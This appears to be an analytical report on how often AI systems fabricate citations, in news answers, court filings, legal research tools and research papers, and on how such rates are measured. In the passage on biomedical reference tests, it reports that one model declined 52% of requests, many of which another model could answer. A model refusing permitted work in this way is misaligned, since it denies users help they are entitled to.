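Lifting the blocks on the broadcasters' websites made the test less like ordinary use. The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, put 100 news queries to AI tools without having the blocks lifted. IPPR's *ChatGPT draws more on GB News, Al Jazeera, and Marie Claire* reports that neither ChatGPT nor Gemini cited the BBC. Users may therefore see fewer distortions of BBC articles than the test suggests, but their answers also lack a source the BBC's journalists would consider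 reliable.

The organisations that judged the answers had a stake in the results. Broadcasters compete with AI assistants for audiences, and the EBU used the findings to press regulators for action. CBC/Radio-Canada is among the media organisations suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. NewsGuard sells data that AI developers can use to improve their models. The EBU study had some protection against bias. The journalists didn't know which assistant they were rating, and project teams checked every significant issue they reported, which was more likely to lower the reported rate of such issues than raise it. But hiding the assistant's name can't correct for a journalist who is strict with AI in general.

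The study rated only AI answers, so it can't show how much more often the assistants mislead people than the news reports they draw on. Rating the broadcasters' own articles by the same criteria would also have given some idea of how strictly the journalists rated. The EBU acknowledges that all news organisations sometimes make errors of this kind, and argues that they have established ways of correcting them.

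## Fabricated citations in court filings

In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined two New York lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury suit against an airline. The lawyers had used ChatGPT to research a brief, which cited at least six nonexistent court decisions, with invented quotations. When the judge and the opposing side questioned the cases, the lawyers stood by them and filed supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written. According to Charlotin's entry on the case, the judge punished them for this as well as for the original error.

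Castel attached one of the fake decisions to his ruling. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis, the two major American legal research services, copied the fake decision's full text into their case law collections, with links to the other fake cases it cited. They removed it within days.

*Mata* was the first case of fictitious authorities to become widely known, though a court in Western Australia had dealt with one about six weeks earlier. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 entries in October 2026, including suspected and disputed cases. Lee recalls that in February 2025 he knew of two or three British cases and, like some other lawyers, thought better technology would soon make them rare.

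### What the database counts

Charlotin's worldwide database is the main source for the number of such cases. It counts court decisions, not filings or false citations, so *Mata* adds one to the total even though its entry lists ten fabricated cases, seven misrepresented ones and a false quotation. A decision qualifies only if it discusses the use of AI in more than a passing reference. Charlotin makes exceptions, at his discretion, for some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed.

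Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the database's October 2026 download and found that only 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers record a professional sanction. Others record a warning or an order to explain.

Charlotin relies partly on readers to send him cases. An early 2026 copy of his database lists Jesse Schaefer as the contributor for nine of the 50 most recent rulings. The pace of new entries therefore depends to some extent on how much time a few volunteers have.

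The database misses many errors. *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, gives three reasons. Many hallucinations go unnoticed, courts don't mention many of those that are noticed, and most American rulings come from state trial courts, whose decisions are hard to find online.

The last of these gaps shows up in a comparison with Lexis and Westlaw, which put a warning on decisions that discuss suspected hallucinations. UNC Law Library gives the number of American decisions on each list in early June 2026:

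| | Federal | State or territorial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin | about 720 | about 340 | 1,058 |
| Lexis | 673 | 216 | 889 |
| Westlaw | 645 | 152 | 797 |

The three lists are within about 10% of each other on federal decisions, so Charlotin's count of those is probably sound. They differ much more on state decisions, where Charlotin has more than twice as many as Westlaw. All three depend on published rulings, so their agreement is not evidence about errors that nobody noticed.

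### Countries, parties and types of error

The United States had 1,116 of the 1,600 entries in June 2026, followed by Canada with 173, Australia with 74 and Britain with 59, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Language and legal tradition probably explain part of this ranking, since lawyers in all four countries argue from past decisions and contributors can read the rulings in English.

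Most recorded cases involve people who represent themselves. Vaquill counted 885 such entries in the United States, or 59%, while lawyers accounted for 39%. In Lee's British collection, 64% of entries involve people without a lawyer, 18% involve lawyers, and the rest are mixed or unclear. Lee cautions that these shares don't show which group makes more errors. That would require knowing how many filings each group prepared with AI.

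The share of each type of error depends on whether one counts cases or errors, just as a chatbot's error rate depends on whether one counts responses or claims. Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026) gives rough totals by case from the database in July, when it held about 1,800 cases. LawDistrict's analysis, reported in Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026), covers 3,609 separate errors.

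| Type of error | Share of cases (Blaze News, calculated) | Share of errors (LawDistrict) |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated case | about 83% | 53% |
| Real case misrepresented | about 42% | 26% |
| False quotation | about 28% | 20% |

The first column adds up to more than 100% because one filing can contain several kinds of error. Fabricated cases are the most common type by either count, but they are the easiest to catch, so both columns probably understate how common misrepresentation is relative to fabrication.

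### Why a count is not an error rate

The number of cases listed has risen quickly. The first figure in this table comes from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), and the last comes from Demir's *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). The right-hand column is calculated.

| Date | Cases listed | Added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
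| 9 June 2025 | 149 | |
| Late December 2025 | 712 | about 3 |
| 9 June 2026 | 1,598 | about 5 |
| 5 September 2026 | 2,022 | 4.8 |
| 19 October 2026 | 2,203 | 4.1 |

These figures have no denominator. Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) notes that the 719 cases listed in January could be called a drop in the ocean of American litigation. But dividing by all litigation would not give the error rate of AI either, because many filings involve no AI. The number of recorded cases is better understood as a product of four terms:

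recorded cases = AI-assisted filings × chance that a filing contains a fabrication × chance that it goes unchecked × chance that someone detects it and a court rules on it

Only the second term describes the model, and it can improve a great deal while the total rises. In this invented example, AI-assisted filings grow tenfold and the chance of a fabrication falls by four fifths:

| | Earlier | Later |
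|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted filings | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Contain a fabrication | 10% | 2% |
| Go unchecked | 20% | 20% |
| Detected and ruled on | 5% | 5% |
| Recorded cases | 100 | 200 |

If a model became five times as reliable but was used ten times as much, recorded cases of fabricated citations could double. They could also double with no change in the model or its use if judges became twice as likely to notice fabrications and write about them.

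Detection has probably improved. Charlotin has built a citation checker called PelAIkan, which in one case from January 2026 found at least two hallucinations in a brief whose citations the court had not established to be false. Opposing lawyers and judges also now know that cited cases may be fake. eDiscovery Today objects that if better detection explained the rise, people would also have found many cases from 2023 and 2024, and they still haven't. Vaquill counted only 18 American lawyer cases from those two years, compared with 207 from 2025. This is good evidence that the rise isn't due to more thorough searching of old rulings. But judges in 2023 may still have overlooked fake citations, because a fabrication that nobody noticed at the time left no ruling to find.

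Almost every entry still records an uncaught error, so the database is direct evidence that errors do damage.

### Has the growth stopped?

Legal Reader reports that the problem is accelerating in American courts, with 574 cases in the first half of 2026, compared with 526 in all of 2025. In September 2026, however, Charlotin said that the number of cases had plateaued, partly because the tools had improved.

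Both can be right about their own figures. Comparing half of 2026 with the whole of 2025 mixes the quiet start of 2025 with its busy end. In July, MPR News (2025) reported that Charlotin had told NPR there were very few cases before April and that they were now "popping up every day". About three quarters of the entries listed by late December were added after June. If American rulings followed the same pattern, roughly 390 of the 526 in 2025 came in the second half of the year, and the increase to 574 in the first half of 2026 was a little under 50%. That is still rapid growth, but a comparison of half-years doesn't show whether the number was still rising within 2026.

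The best way to test whether the pace of rulings has changed is to sort cases by decision date. In the early 2026 copy of the database, the 50 most recent rulings date from 9 to 23 January, and 44 of them are American, or about three a day. The 574 cases in the first half of the year also average about three a day, so the pace seems to have changed little after mid-January.

For the following months there are only totals by date of entry. American entries rose from 1,058 at the start of June to 1,492 on 10 October, an average of 3.3 a day, and some of the additions were older decisions that contributors had only just found. LawDistrict's projection of 1,200 to 1,300 cases for 2026 also implies only slightly more in the second half than in the first. On balance, the American figures fit Charlotin's plateau better than continued acceleration, though the plateau is much higher than the 2025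 average.

Counts over shorter periods can be misleadingly high or low. On 31 March, American courts issued 17 of these decisions, more than five times the daily average.

The fall in new cases per quarter that Robert reported also calls for caution, because the count for the latest quarter always omits cases that are discovered later. Demir's October figures include 1,264 cases from 2026 and 939 from earlier years. The database listed only 712 cases in late December 2025, so contributors found about 230 of the earlier cases, roughly a quarter of them, after the year had ended or in its last few days. A fair comparison would count the cases known a fixed time after the end of each quarter.

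Another delay comes between the filing and the ruling. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, excluded one matter because the court had questioned a lawyer about hallucinations at a hearing but had not yet issued a written opinion. In January 2026, a Michigan court refused to consider a legal analysis that a self-represented plaintiff had produced with ChatGPT-4o, whose successor had come out the previous August. A ruling can therefore concern a model that is a generation old, and an improvement released today will take months to affect the count.

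### Are better models the reason?

If AI-assisted filings are still increasing, a plateau means that at least one of the other three factors has fallen. Models may fabricate citations less often, people may check them more, or courts may write about fabrications less because they are no longer surprised by them. Charlotin's explanation, better tools, could include both better models and more checking, since citation checkers are also tools.

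A test of the models only partly supports his explanation. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 prompts for legal documents to eight models, each of which had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT between late 2023 and late 2025. They looked up the roughly 8,000 resulting citations in Westlaw and CourtListener, a free collection of court opinions. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if its name and reference belonged to different cases.

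| Model | Hallucinated citations |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 25% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 1.23% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.57% |

The fabrication rate fell by about 95% and then rose to more than five times its lowest level, though GPT-5.1, the last model in the series, still fabricated far less than GPT-3.5. The researchers conclude that the problem is not temporary. But the later increase could be a setback specific to GPT-5.1, which was also less accurate than the models before and after it in OpenAI's own tests with web browsing.

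The risk per document is higher than these per-citation rates. If a brief has ten citations and fabrications are independent, the chance that at least one is fabricated is about 12% at GPT-4o's rate and about 49% at GPT-5.1's. Liu and colleagues found that newer models also put more citations in each document, which raises this risk further, and that they cite less famous cases, which are harder to check.

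The number of court cases is a poor measure of how often models fabricate citations. Cases involving American lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 207 in 2025, while in this test free ChatGPT's rate of hallucinated citations fell by at least three quarters from GPT-3.5's level. Greater use, less checking and better detection must have more than offset that improvement, though the database can't show how much each contributed.

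### Which lawyers and which tools

Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, used the database to study the American lawyers whom courts had caught. She examined 114 cases up to early October 2025, involving 129 law firms or government offices. Half were solo practices, and another 40% were firms of two to 25 lawyers. Only two firms had more than 1,000 lawyers. The lawyer responsible represented the plaintiff in 56% of cases and the defendant in 31%.

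This does not establish that lawyers at small firms are more careless with AI. Pfefferkorn describes the profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so they would make up a large part of any sample, and she doesn't compare the 90% with their share of court filings. Small firms may have less money for research subscriptions and fewer colleagues to check a draft. Large firms may also be better at catching an error before a judge writes about it. But Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street firm, apologised to a federal judge in April 2026 for about three dozen errors, according to Blaze News. The firm attributed some of them to clerical mistakes.

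Pfefferkorn's cases are not fully independent. Five lawyers appeared in more than one of them, and one family-court lawyer accounted for four in 30 days.

There is little evidence about which AI tools were used. Pfefferkorn found a tool named in 34 of her 114 cases, and a year later Vaquill found one named in 117 of 587. The database lists the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified" in most of the other entries.

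| Tool named in American lawyer cases | Pfefferkorn, October 2025 | Vaquill, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT or another GPT model | 18 | about 57 |
| Claude | 5 | 14 |
| Copilot | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini | 3 | 5 |
| Perplexity | 1 | 3 |

In both years, ChatGPT appears in about half of the cases that name a tool. This may only be because more lawyers use it. These cases may also be atypical, because the court usually learns which tool was used from the lawyer, who may find it less embarrassing to blame a respected legal product than a free chatbot.

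Products made for lawyers appear in roughly 30 to 40 of the entries in Vaquill's count. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, which belongs to Westlaw's parent company, Thomson Reuters. In *Gharavi v. Google*, a lawyer cited a nonexistent criminal case after finding it on Bloomberg Law. The court accepted this as an honest mistake and imposed no penalty.

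Charlotin thinks free models that don't search are more likely to fabricate citations. This is plausible, because a model without search must reconstruct citations from memory, and legal citations follow a fixed format that is easy to imitate. The HalluHard results support his view, though on a different kind of question. Web search removed most of the nonexistent references but helped less in ensuring that real sources supported the claims. If more litigants use models with search, fabricated cases should become rarer, and misrepresented cases should make up a growing share of the remaining errors.

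### How often legal research tools are wrong

Tests of commercial legal research tools can measure an error rate because the total number of questions is known. In the best-known test, *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put more than 200 legal questions to three products and to GPT-4. They published their questions and analysis plan in advance, which prevented them from choosing questions after seeing the answers, and they checked the answers by hand. The study appeared in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* in 2025, but it tested the products as they were in the first half of 2024.

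All three products used *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which the software searches a collection of legal documents and gives the relevant ones to a language model to write the answer. Their makers had presented this as a near-complete solution to hallucination. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

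Magesh and colleagues counted a response as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. They counted a response as incomplete if the tool refused to answer, failed to address the question or gave no proper source. The table uses calculated values for the incomplete shares of the first two tools, the accurate share of the third and the whole last column.

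| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | under 23% | over 60% | about 17% | over 42% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had about the same hallucination rate across all questions. But Ask Practical Law AI, another Thomson Reuters product, gave a complete answer to fewer than 40% of the questions, and when it did, it was wrong about as often as Westlaw's tool. With around 200 questions, the rates have a margin of error of five to seven percentage points, so the gap between Lexis+ AI and Westlaw is unlikely to be due to chance.

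The results don't quite refute LexisNexis's promise, which, read narrowly, covers only whether a linked document exists. A tool could meet that standard and still describe the document wrongly or cite a decision that a later court had overturned. On one test question, Lexis+ AI applied the abortion standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, a real and relevant case that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. A lawyer who took "hallucination-free" to mean that the answers were reliable would have been badly misled. The Thomson Reuters claim is harder to defend, because Westlaw's tool was wrong on a third of the questions. In one answer, it invented a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules.

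Retrieval did help. GPT-4 did worse than the legal tools in the test by Magesh and colleagues, and earlier research they cite found that general-purpose models hallucinated on 58% to 82% of legal questions. But Magesh and colleagues designed their questions partly to find weaknesses. A lawyer's everyday questions may be easier, so the error rate in ordinary use may be lower than the 17% to 33% they measured.

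The age of the tools is a bigger problem than the questions. People still quote the range as if it were current. UNC Law Library, for example, wrote in June 2026 that these systems hallucinate "at rates of 17%-33%". Their makers have had more than two years to improve the search and replace the underlying models. Recent rulings show that errors still occur. According to Demir, a federal court in New York reviewed filings in October 2026 whose author had taken legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. But such rulings can't show how often the tool is wrong.

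### Newer tests of models and citation checkers

Demir's own test covers newer models, though not the commercial research products. It uses CaseHOLD, a benchmark made from American court opinions. In each question, the model reads a passage that cites a case and picks which of five *holdings*, or statements of what a court decided, belongs to that case. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", and in 1,670 of the 5,314 questions replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case. In those questions, the model should choose the sixth option.

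Most models chose a wrong holding instead. Among six general language models, the rate ranged from 38% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 86% for GPT-4o-mini, with Claude Haiku 5.5 at 81%. These rates cover only the questions with no correct holding. Gemini answered 78% of the full set correctly. Most of the six are small, cheap models, and Demir ran them with as little reasoning as possible, so flagship models may well do better. The test is still relevant to the courts because it isolates a failure that is common there. In 933 of the 2,203 cases in Charlotin's database, someone cited a real authority for something it doesn't support.

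The most cautious system in the test was Jev, a "decision model" that gives each option a probability instead of writing text. It chose a wrong holding in 30% of the questions that had no correct one, but it also rejected the correct holding in 26% of the questions that had one. Demir got a better balance by accepting Gemini's answer only when a second decision model agreed. As a share of all questions, wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4%, but those a person would have to review unnecessarily rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

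Software that checks finished documents has the same trade-off. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs written before ChatGPT and asked AI systems to find them. GPT-5, with access to legal searches, found 84% of the errors, but about six in ten of the passages it flagged contained no error. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, found only 63% of the errors, but its false alarm rate was lower, at about one in four flagged passages. Half of the excerpts from briefs contained a planted error. Errors are rarer in ordinary filings, so false alarms would make up a larger share of the warnings.

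Most of the systems found over 80% of the nonexistent cases and mismatched names, but none could reliably detect wrong page numbers. Part of the difficulty was that some genuine cases were missing from CourtListener, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66% of those as errors. Lawyers with a Westlaw or Lexis subscription can quickly check whether such a case exists, but people representing themselves, who account for most of the American cases involving fabricated citations, often can't.

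## Fabricated references in research papers and reports

Researchers can calculate a rate of fabricated references for research papers, unlike for court filings. A conference publishes every paper it accepts, so they can check all the references and divide the number of fabricated ones by the total. This rate is not an error rate for AI, since many authors don't get their references from a model.

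### How a checker decides that a reference is fabricated

In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) checked 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security between 2020 and 2025. Their software splits each reference into title, authors, year and venue. It then looks for the title in DBLP, an index of computer science papers, then in Google Scholar, and finally on the open web. If it finds nothing, a language model splits the reference again, in case the first split was wrong, and the search restarts.

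The software compares the cited title with the closest match by counting the single-character changes that would turn one into the other. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, a similar scan of language-processing conferences, give the formula:

similarity = 1 − character changes ÷ length of the longer title

Both studies set the similarity threshold at 0.9. A 60-character title with three typing errors has a similarity of 0.95 and passes. With seven errors, the similarity falls to 0.88 and a person checks the reference.

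Most references that software flags are not fabricated. In *GhostCite*, sixteen research assistants spent about a month checking 2,530 flagged references. Of these, 51% were real papers and 19% were websites, code repositories and other non-academic sources. Another 739 (29%) were invalid, of which 603 were untraceable and 136 were real works with seriously wrong details. Some of the untraceable references probably point to internal or restricted documents, so they may be genuine. Sakai and colleagues confirmed a fabricated reference in only 295 of the 2,950 papers their software had flagged.

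Checkers can flag real references as fabricated for several reasons. Authors mistype or shorten titles, and software misreads PDFs. A paper that first appeared as a preprint may have a different year and venue once a journal publishes it, so a checker that compares those details can mistake a reference to the preprint for a fabricated one. Databases also have gaps, especially for very new papers and non-English journals.

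*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) shows how errors in checking can inflate the count of fabricated references. The first version of the study reported that 17% of the references in 50 survey papers on language models were untraceable. İlter then repeated the check using the papers' source files instead of their PDFs and found that none of the 939 flagged references was fabricated. Some were flagged because a faulty search pattern had added stray text to the end of valid identifiers. The new check found 13 fabricated references among 9,012 (0.14%), 11 of them in two papers.

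Hand checking matters because fabricated references are rare. According to The Decoder, the open-source checker CiteAudit wrongly flagged 167 of 3,586 genuine references (4.7%) in one test. At the rate *GhostCite* found, 100,000 references would include about 34 invalid ones, and a checker with CiteAudit's error rate would also wrongly flag about 4,700 genuine ones.

Checkers also miss fabrications. *GhostCite* reports no errors in 400 references that had passed its check, but a sample of that size can't rule out a miss rate as high as about 0.75%, over 20 times the share of invalid references it reports. Checking only titles lets through references that pair a real title with invented authors. Nine of the 13 fabrications in İlter's study mixed details of a real work with invented authors and an altered title or venue, and an automatic comparison of author names caught only two of them.

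### Rates at conferences and in journals

The best-known scan comes from GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection tools and so has an interest in finding fabrications. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, report at least 100 confirmed fabricated citations across 4,841 papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The citations were in 51 papers according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*, and in at least 53 according to Fortune (2026), which is about 1% of the papers by either count.

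The company also found 50 hallucinated citations in papers under review at another AI conference, ICLR 2026. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) cites a finding of at least one hallucination in 60 of 300 sampled ICLR papers, or 20%. These papers had not yet been accepted and could still be corrected, so the 20% is not comparable with the 1% for NeurIPS.

Three larger studies compare different years: *GhostCite*, the scan by Sakai and colleagues, and the audit of biomedical papers in *The Lancet*, led by Maxim Topaz. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* gives its rates by paper, and the table converts them into percentages.

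| Papers scanned | Affected papers, earlier | Affected papers, latest |
|---|---|---|
| AI and security conferences (*GhostCite*) | 0.89% (2020–2024 average) | 1.61% (2025) |
| Language-processing conferences (Sakai and colleagues) | 0.28% (2024) | 2.59% (2025) |
| Biomedical journals (Retraction Watch) | 0.04% (2023) | 0.36% (early 2026) |

All three rates rose, but the levels are hard to compare because the studies count different things. *GhostCite* also counts real papers cited with badly wrong titles, an error that existed before ChatGPT. The most frequent such error, a wrong title for "AugMix", appeared in 16 papers, apparently because a conference website's "cite" button supplies it. If such ordinary errors stayed at their 2020–2024 level, AI would account for a little under half of the affected papers in 2025.

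*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) found a much higher rate at NeurIPS, where about one in 20 papers from 2025 had at least two likely hallucinated references. The same was true of that year's papers at USENIX Security, a computer security conference. The study's definition probably explains much of the gap, because it also covers real works cited with a substantially wrong list of authors. It excludes ordinary differences in year, venue or publication status.

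There is less evidence from 2026. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found at least one hallucinated reference in 2.3% of the papers at SIGCSE TS 2026, a computing education conference. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that ACL 2026, a language-processing conference, found references to nonexistent work in more than 100 accepted papers during its final checks. If conferences make authors correct the errors such checks find, the rate of fabricated references in published papers could start falling even if models don't improve.

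### The share of papers and the share of references

The share of affected papers is much larger than the share of fabricated references, just as a chatbot's response-level error rate exceeds its claim-level rate. In *GhostCite*:

739 invalid references ÷ 2,199,409 references = 0.034%, or about 1 in 3,000

604 affected papers ÷ 56,381 papers = 1.07%, or about 1 in 93

The share of papers with an invalid reference is 32 times the share of references that are invalid, because the average paper has 39 references and one invalid reference is enough for it to count. If invalid references were spread at random, about 1.3% of papers would have at least one (1 − (1 − 0.000336)^39). The actual share is lower because some papers contain several, up to nine.

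The two measures can also grow at different speeds. The *Lancet* audit's widely quoted twelvefold increase is in the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, while the share of affected papers rose about tenfold, from 1 in 2,828 to 1 in 277. The first measure rose faster because affected papers now contain more fabricated references each, about 1.6 on average in early 2026.

### Two estimates for the same archive

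In the largest study, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked up 111 million references from four archives and tracked the share that had no match. They treated the share before ChatGPT as the normal rate of typing errors and database gaps, and counted only the excess as hallucinated, which avoids having to judge individual references. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv (biology preprints), 0.27% in PubMed Central (biomedical journal articles), 0.39% on arXiv (preprints in physics, mathematics and computer science) and 1.91% on SSRN (working papers in social science and law).

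The *Lancet* audit also covered PubMed Central. According to The Decoder, it found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025. It checked about 39 references per paper, so roughly 0.013% of references were fabricated, a twentieth of the estimate by Zhao and colleagues.

Part of the gap may come from references that the *Lancet* audit didn't check. It covered about 97 million of some 125 million references, figures that Topaz discusses with 林 (2026) in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article argues that the audit left out references without a working identifier, which probably include the most blatant fabrications. The two estimates would agree if about 1.2% of the unchecked references were fabricated. But Zhao and colleagues' method also counts anything else that has made references harder to match since 2022, such as more citations of obscure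 sources. The true rate probably lies between the two estimates.

Both studies place the start of the steep rise in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. To explain the delay, the *Lancet* authors point to the 100 to 200 days that a paper usually takes from submission to publication. Publication time can't be the whole explanation, because arXiv posts papers without waiting for peer review and its rate rose at the same time. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the cause was the arrival of AI search and research assistants, which add references automatically. They also found more hallucinated references in fields where authors use AI more in their writing, so AI very likely caused much of the rise.

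### What happens when researchers ask models for references

Models fabricate references far more often than authors publish fabricated ones. In an early test by Walters and Wilder, described in *AI-assisted peer review*, ChatGPT wrote 84 literature reviews with 636 citations. GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its citations and GPT-4 fabricated 18%.

Later models haven't always done better. *GhostCite* asked 13 models, mostly from 2025, for lists of computer science papers. The share of invalid references ranged from 14% for a DeepSeek model to 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan, with GPT-5 at 51%. This doesn't show that GPT-5 is worse than GPT-4, which was tested on different tasks. Models were especially unreliable on recent work. About 28% of the references dated 2000 were invalid, compared with 99% of those dated 2025, many of which would postdate the models' training data.

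*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent large test. The researchers removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models released between March 2023 and May 2026 to supply it without web search. A reference counted as fabricated if its title matched nothing in four databases. Overall, 55% of responses were fabricated. For the five models released in 2026, the share was 35%, and only 32% of their responses had the title, identifier, journal, year and authors all correct.

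The choice of passages may have made the task harder than usual. In 50 of the 69 passages, the removed reference was itself a published fabrication, and some of those passages may have no real paper that fits. The models rarely reproduced these fabrications and usually generated new ones.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10%, because it declined to answer 52% of the time. When it did answer, it fabricated 21% of its references. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never declined and fabricated 13%. It named a real paper with a working identifier in 77% of its responses, compared with at most 38% for Opus 4.8, so Opus 4.8 declined many requests that another model could have met. But Sonnet 4.5 got the authors right in only 29% of the real papers it identified. Across all models, the typical mistake was a correct first author followed by invented co-authors, which the scans that check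 only titles would miss.

Web search should reduce fabrication, because the model can copy details from an existing record. In the HalluHard tests, it removed most, but not all, of the nonexistent references. *GhostCite* found no consistent effect from search, but warns that the outside service it used to reach the models may not have activated the developers' full search tools. HalluHard is therefore the better guide to what search can do. Search may also explain why the analysis reported by *Nature*, in which the newest models almost never cited nonexistent sources, had much better results than the test by Topaz and colleagues.

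### Why so few fabrications reach print

The 35% for the 2026 models is about 130 times the 0.27% that Zhao and colleagues estimate for PubMed Central. The two figures are compatible, because a fabricated reference has to pass through several stages before publication:

published rate = share of references taken from a model × share of those that are fabricated × share of fabrications that nobody removes

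If the middle term, the fabrication rate, is 35%, the other two must multiply to about 0.8%. For example, authors could have taken 5% of their references from a model, with about 15% of the fabrications surviving, or 1%, with about 77% surviving. We can't tell from the published rate alone which is closer to the truth. If authors use models with search, the fabrication rate is lower and the other two terms can be larger.

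Many authors probably don't ask a model for references. In *GhostCite*'s survey of 94 researchers, 87% of those who answered the question about AI use said they used AI tools in their research, and nearly all of these users polished text with them. But 73% of respondents prepared their references mainly with Google Scholar's "cite" button. The sample is small, and people may overstate how careful they are.

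AI tools can also add fabricated references that authors didn't ask for. Topaz began his audit after an AI tool added one while polishing one of his own papers. He told CBS News, in *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, that the reference passed several layers of peer review before an editor caught it.

Reviewers and moderators remove few of the fabricated references that reach them. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of nonexistent references submitted to arXiv pass its moderation. When they traced bioRxiv preprints to their published versions, 85% of the hallucinated references remained. In the *GhostCite* survey, 77% of the 30 reviewers said they didn't check references thoroughly. Since these checks catch so little, most of the difference in fabricated references between raw model output and published papers must arise earlier, when authors choose their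 sources and check their drafts.

### Official and consultancy reports

Fabricated references also get past review in large organisations. Retraction Watch found at least 14 in a World Bank paper on obesity trends. Zhao and colleagues cite a *Science* article about fake citations in a US government report on children's health. *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...AI hallucinations* (Hale, 2026) describes a similar case at a consultancy.

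These cases show that professional review can fail, but not how often, because they drew public attention only because of their errors. Zhao and colleagues expect fabrications to be more common in government and corporate documents than in science, where databases make references easy to check. Their data cover only research papers, so they couldn't test this.

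## Whether real questions are harder than benchmark questions

If AI systems make more errors in use than on benchmarks, one possible reason is that people ask them harder questions. The argument runs like this:

1. Real questions differ from test questions.
2. On balance, real questions are harder.
3. Models make more errors on harder questions.

Therefore, benchmark error rates understate errors in use.

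It is uncertain whether real questions are harder on balance than test questions, because some features of ordinary use make a model's task harder and others make it easier.

### What can make real questions hard

The answer to a real question often depends on where or when someone asks it, unlike the answer to a SimpleQA question. Norman and colleagues give the example of American elections, whose rules differ from state to state. Models have told voters the wrong dates for early voting. One model, when asked how to find the date on an official website, described a series of pages that didn't exist. Norman and colleagues argue that AI researchers can't write good test questions in a field they don't know, because they can't tell which details matter.

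The problem is worse for benchmarks translated from English. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *K-FinHallu*, point out that such tests miss concepts like *jeonse*, a Korean lease in which the tenant pays a large deposit instead of monthly rent. Their benchmark uses Korean financial documents and follow-up questions that refer back to earlier answers. But it tests whether models can spot errors the researchers planted, so it doesn't show how often financial chatbots make such errors.

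Questions about recent events and questions built on a false premise are hard too, as the EBU and NewsGuard found. People may also ask for more detail than researchers expect. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) compares assistants' conversations with real people to their conversations with language models playing the user. The conversations with people contained significantly more hallucinations, which the paper attributes to requests for specifics such as a weather forecast or a web address. However, the participants marked the hallucinations in their own conversations, while outside annotators marked those in the simulated ones, so part of the difference may come from who was checking.

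### HalluHard

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these difficulties in one benchmark. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Most of the legal questions come from Magesh and colleagues' test of legal research tools. After the model answers, a second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation contains three answers. Every prompt includes an instruction to cite sources.

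A grader model picks out claims that have a citation, searches for the source and reads its full text, including PDFs. A claim fails if the reference is wrong or the source doesn't fully support the claim. To limit costs, the researchers used 100 opening questions in each of the first three subjects and checked up to five claims per answer. For programming, they counted the share of answers with at least one invention, such as a nonexistent package or function.

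| Model and setting | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 77% | 97% | 95% | 71% | 85% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 47% | 87% | 84% | 41% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 46% | 79% | 73% | 37% | 59% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 34% | 75% | 74% | 32% | 54% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with web search | 36% | 53% | 49% | 16% | 38% |
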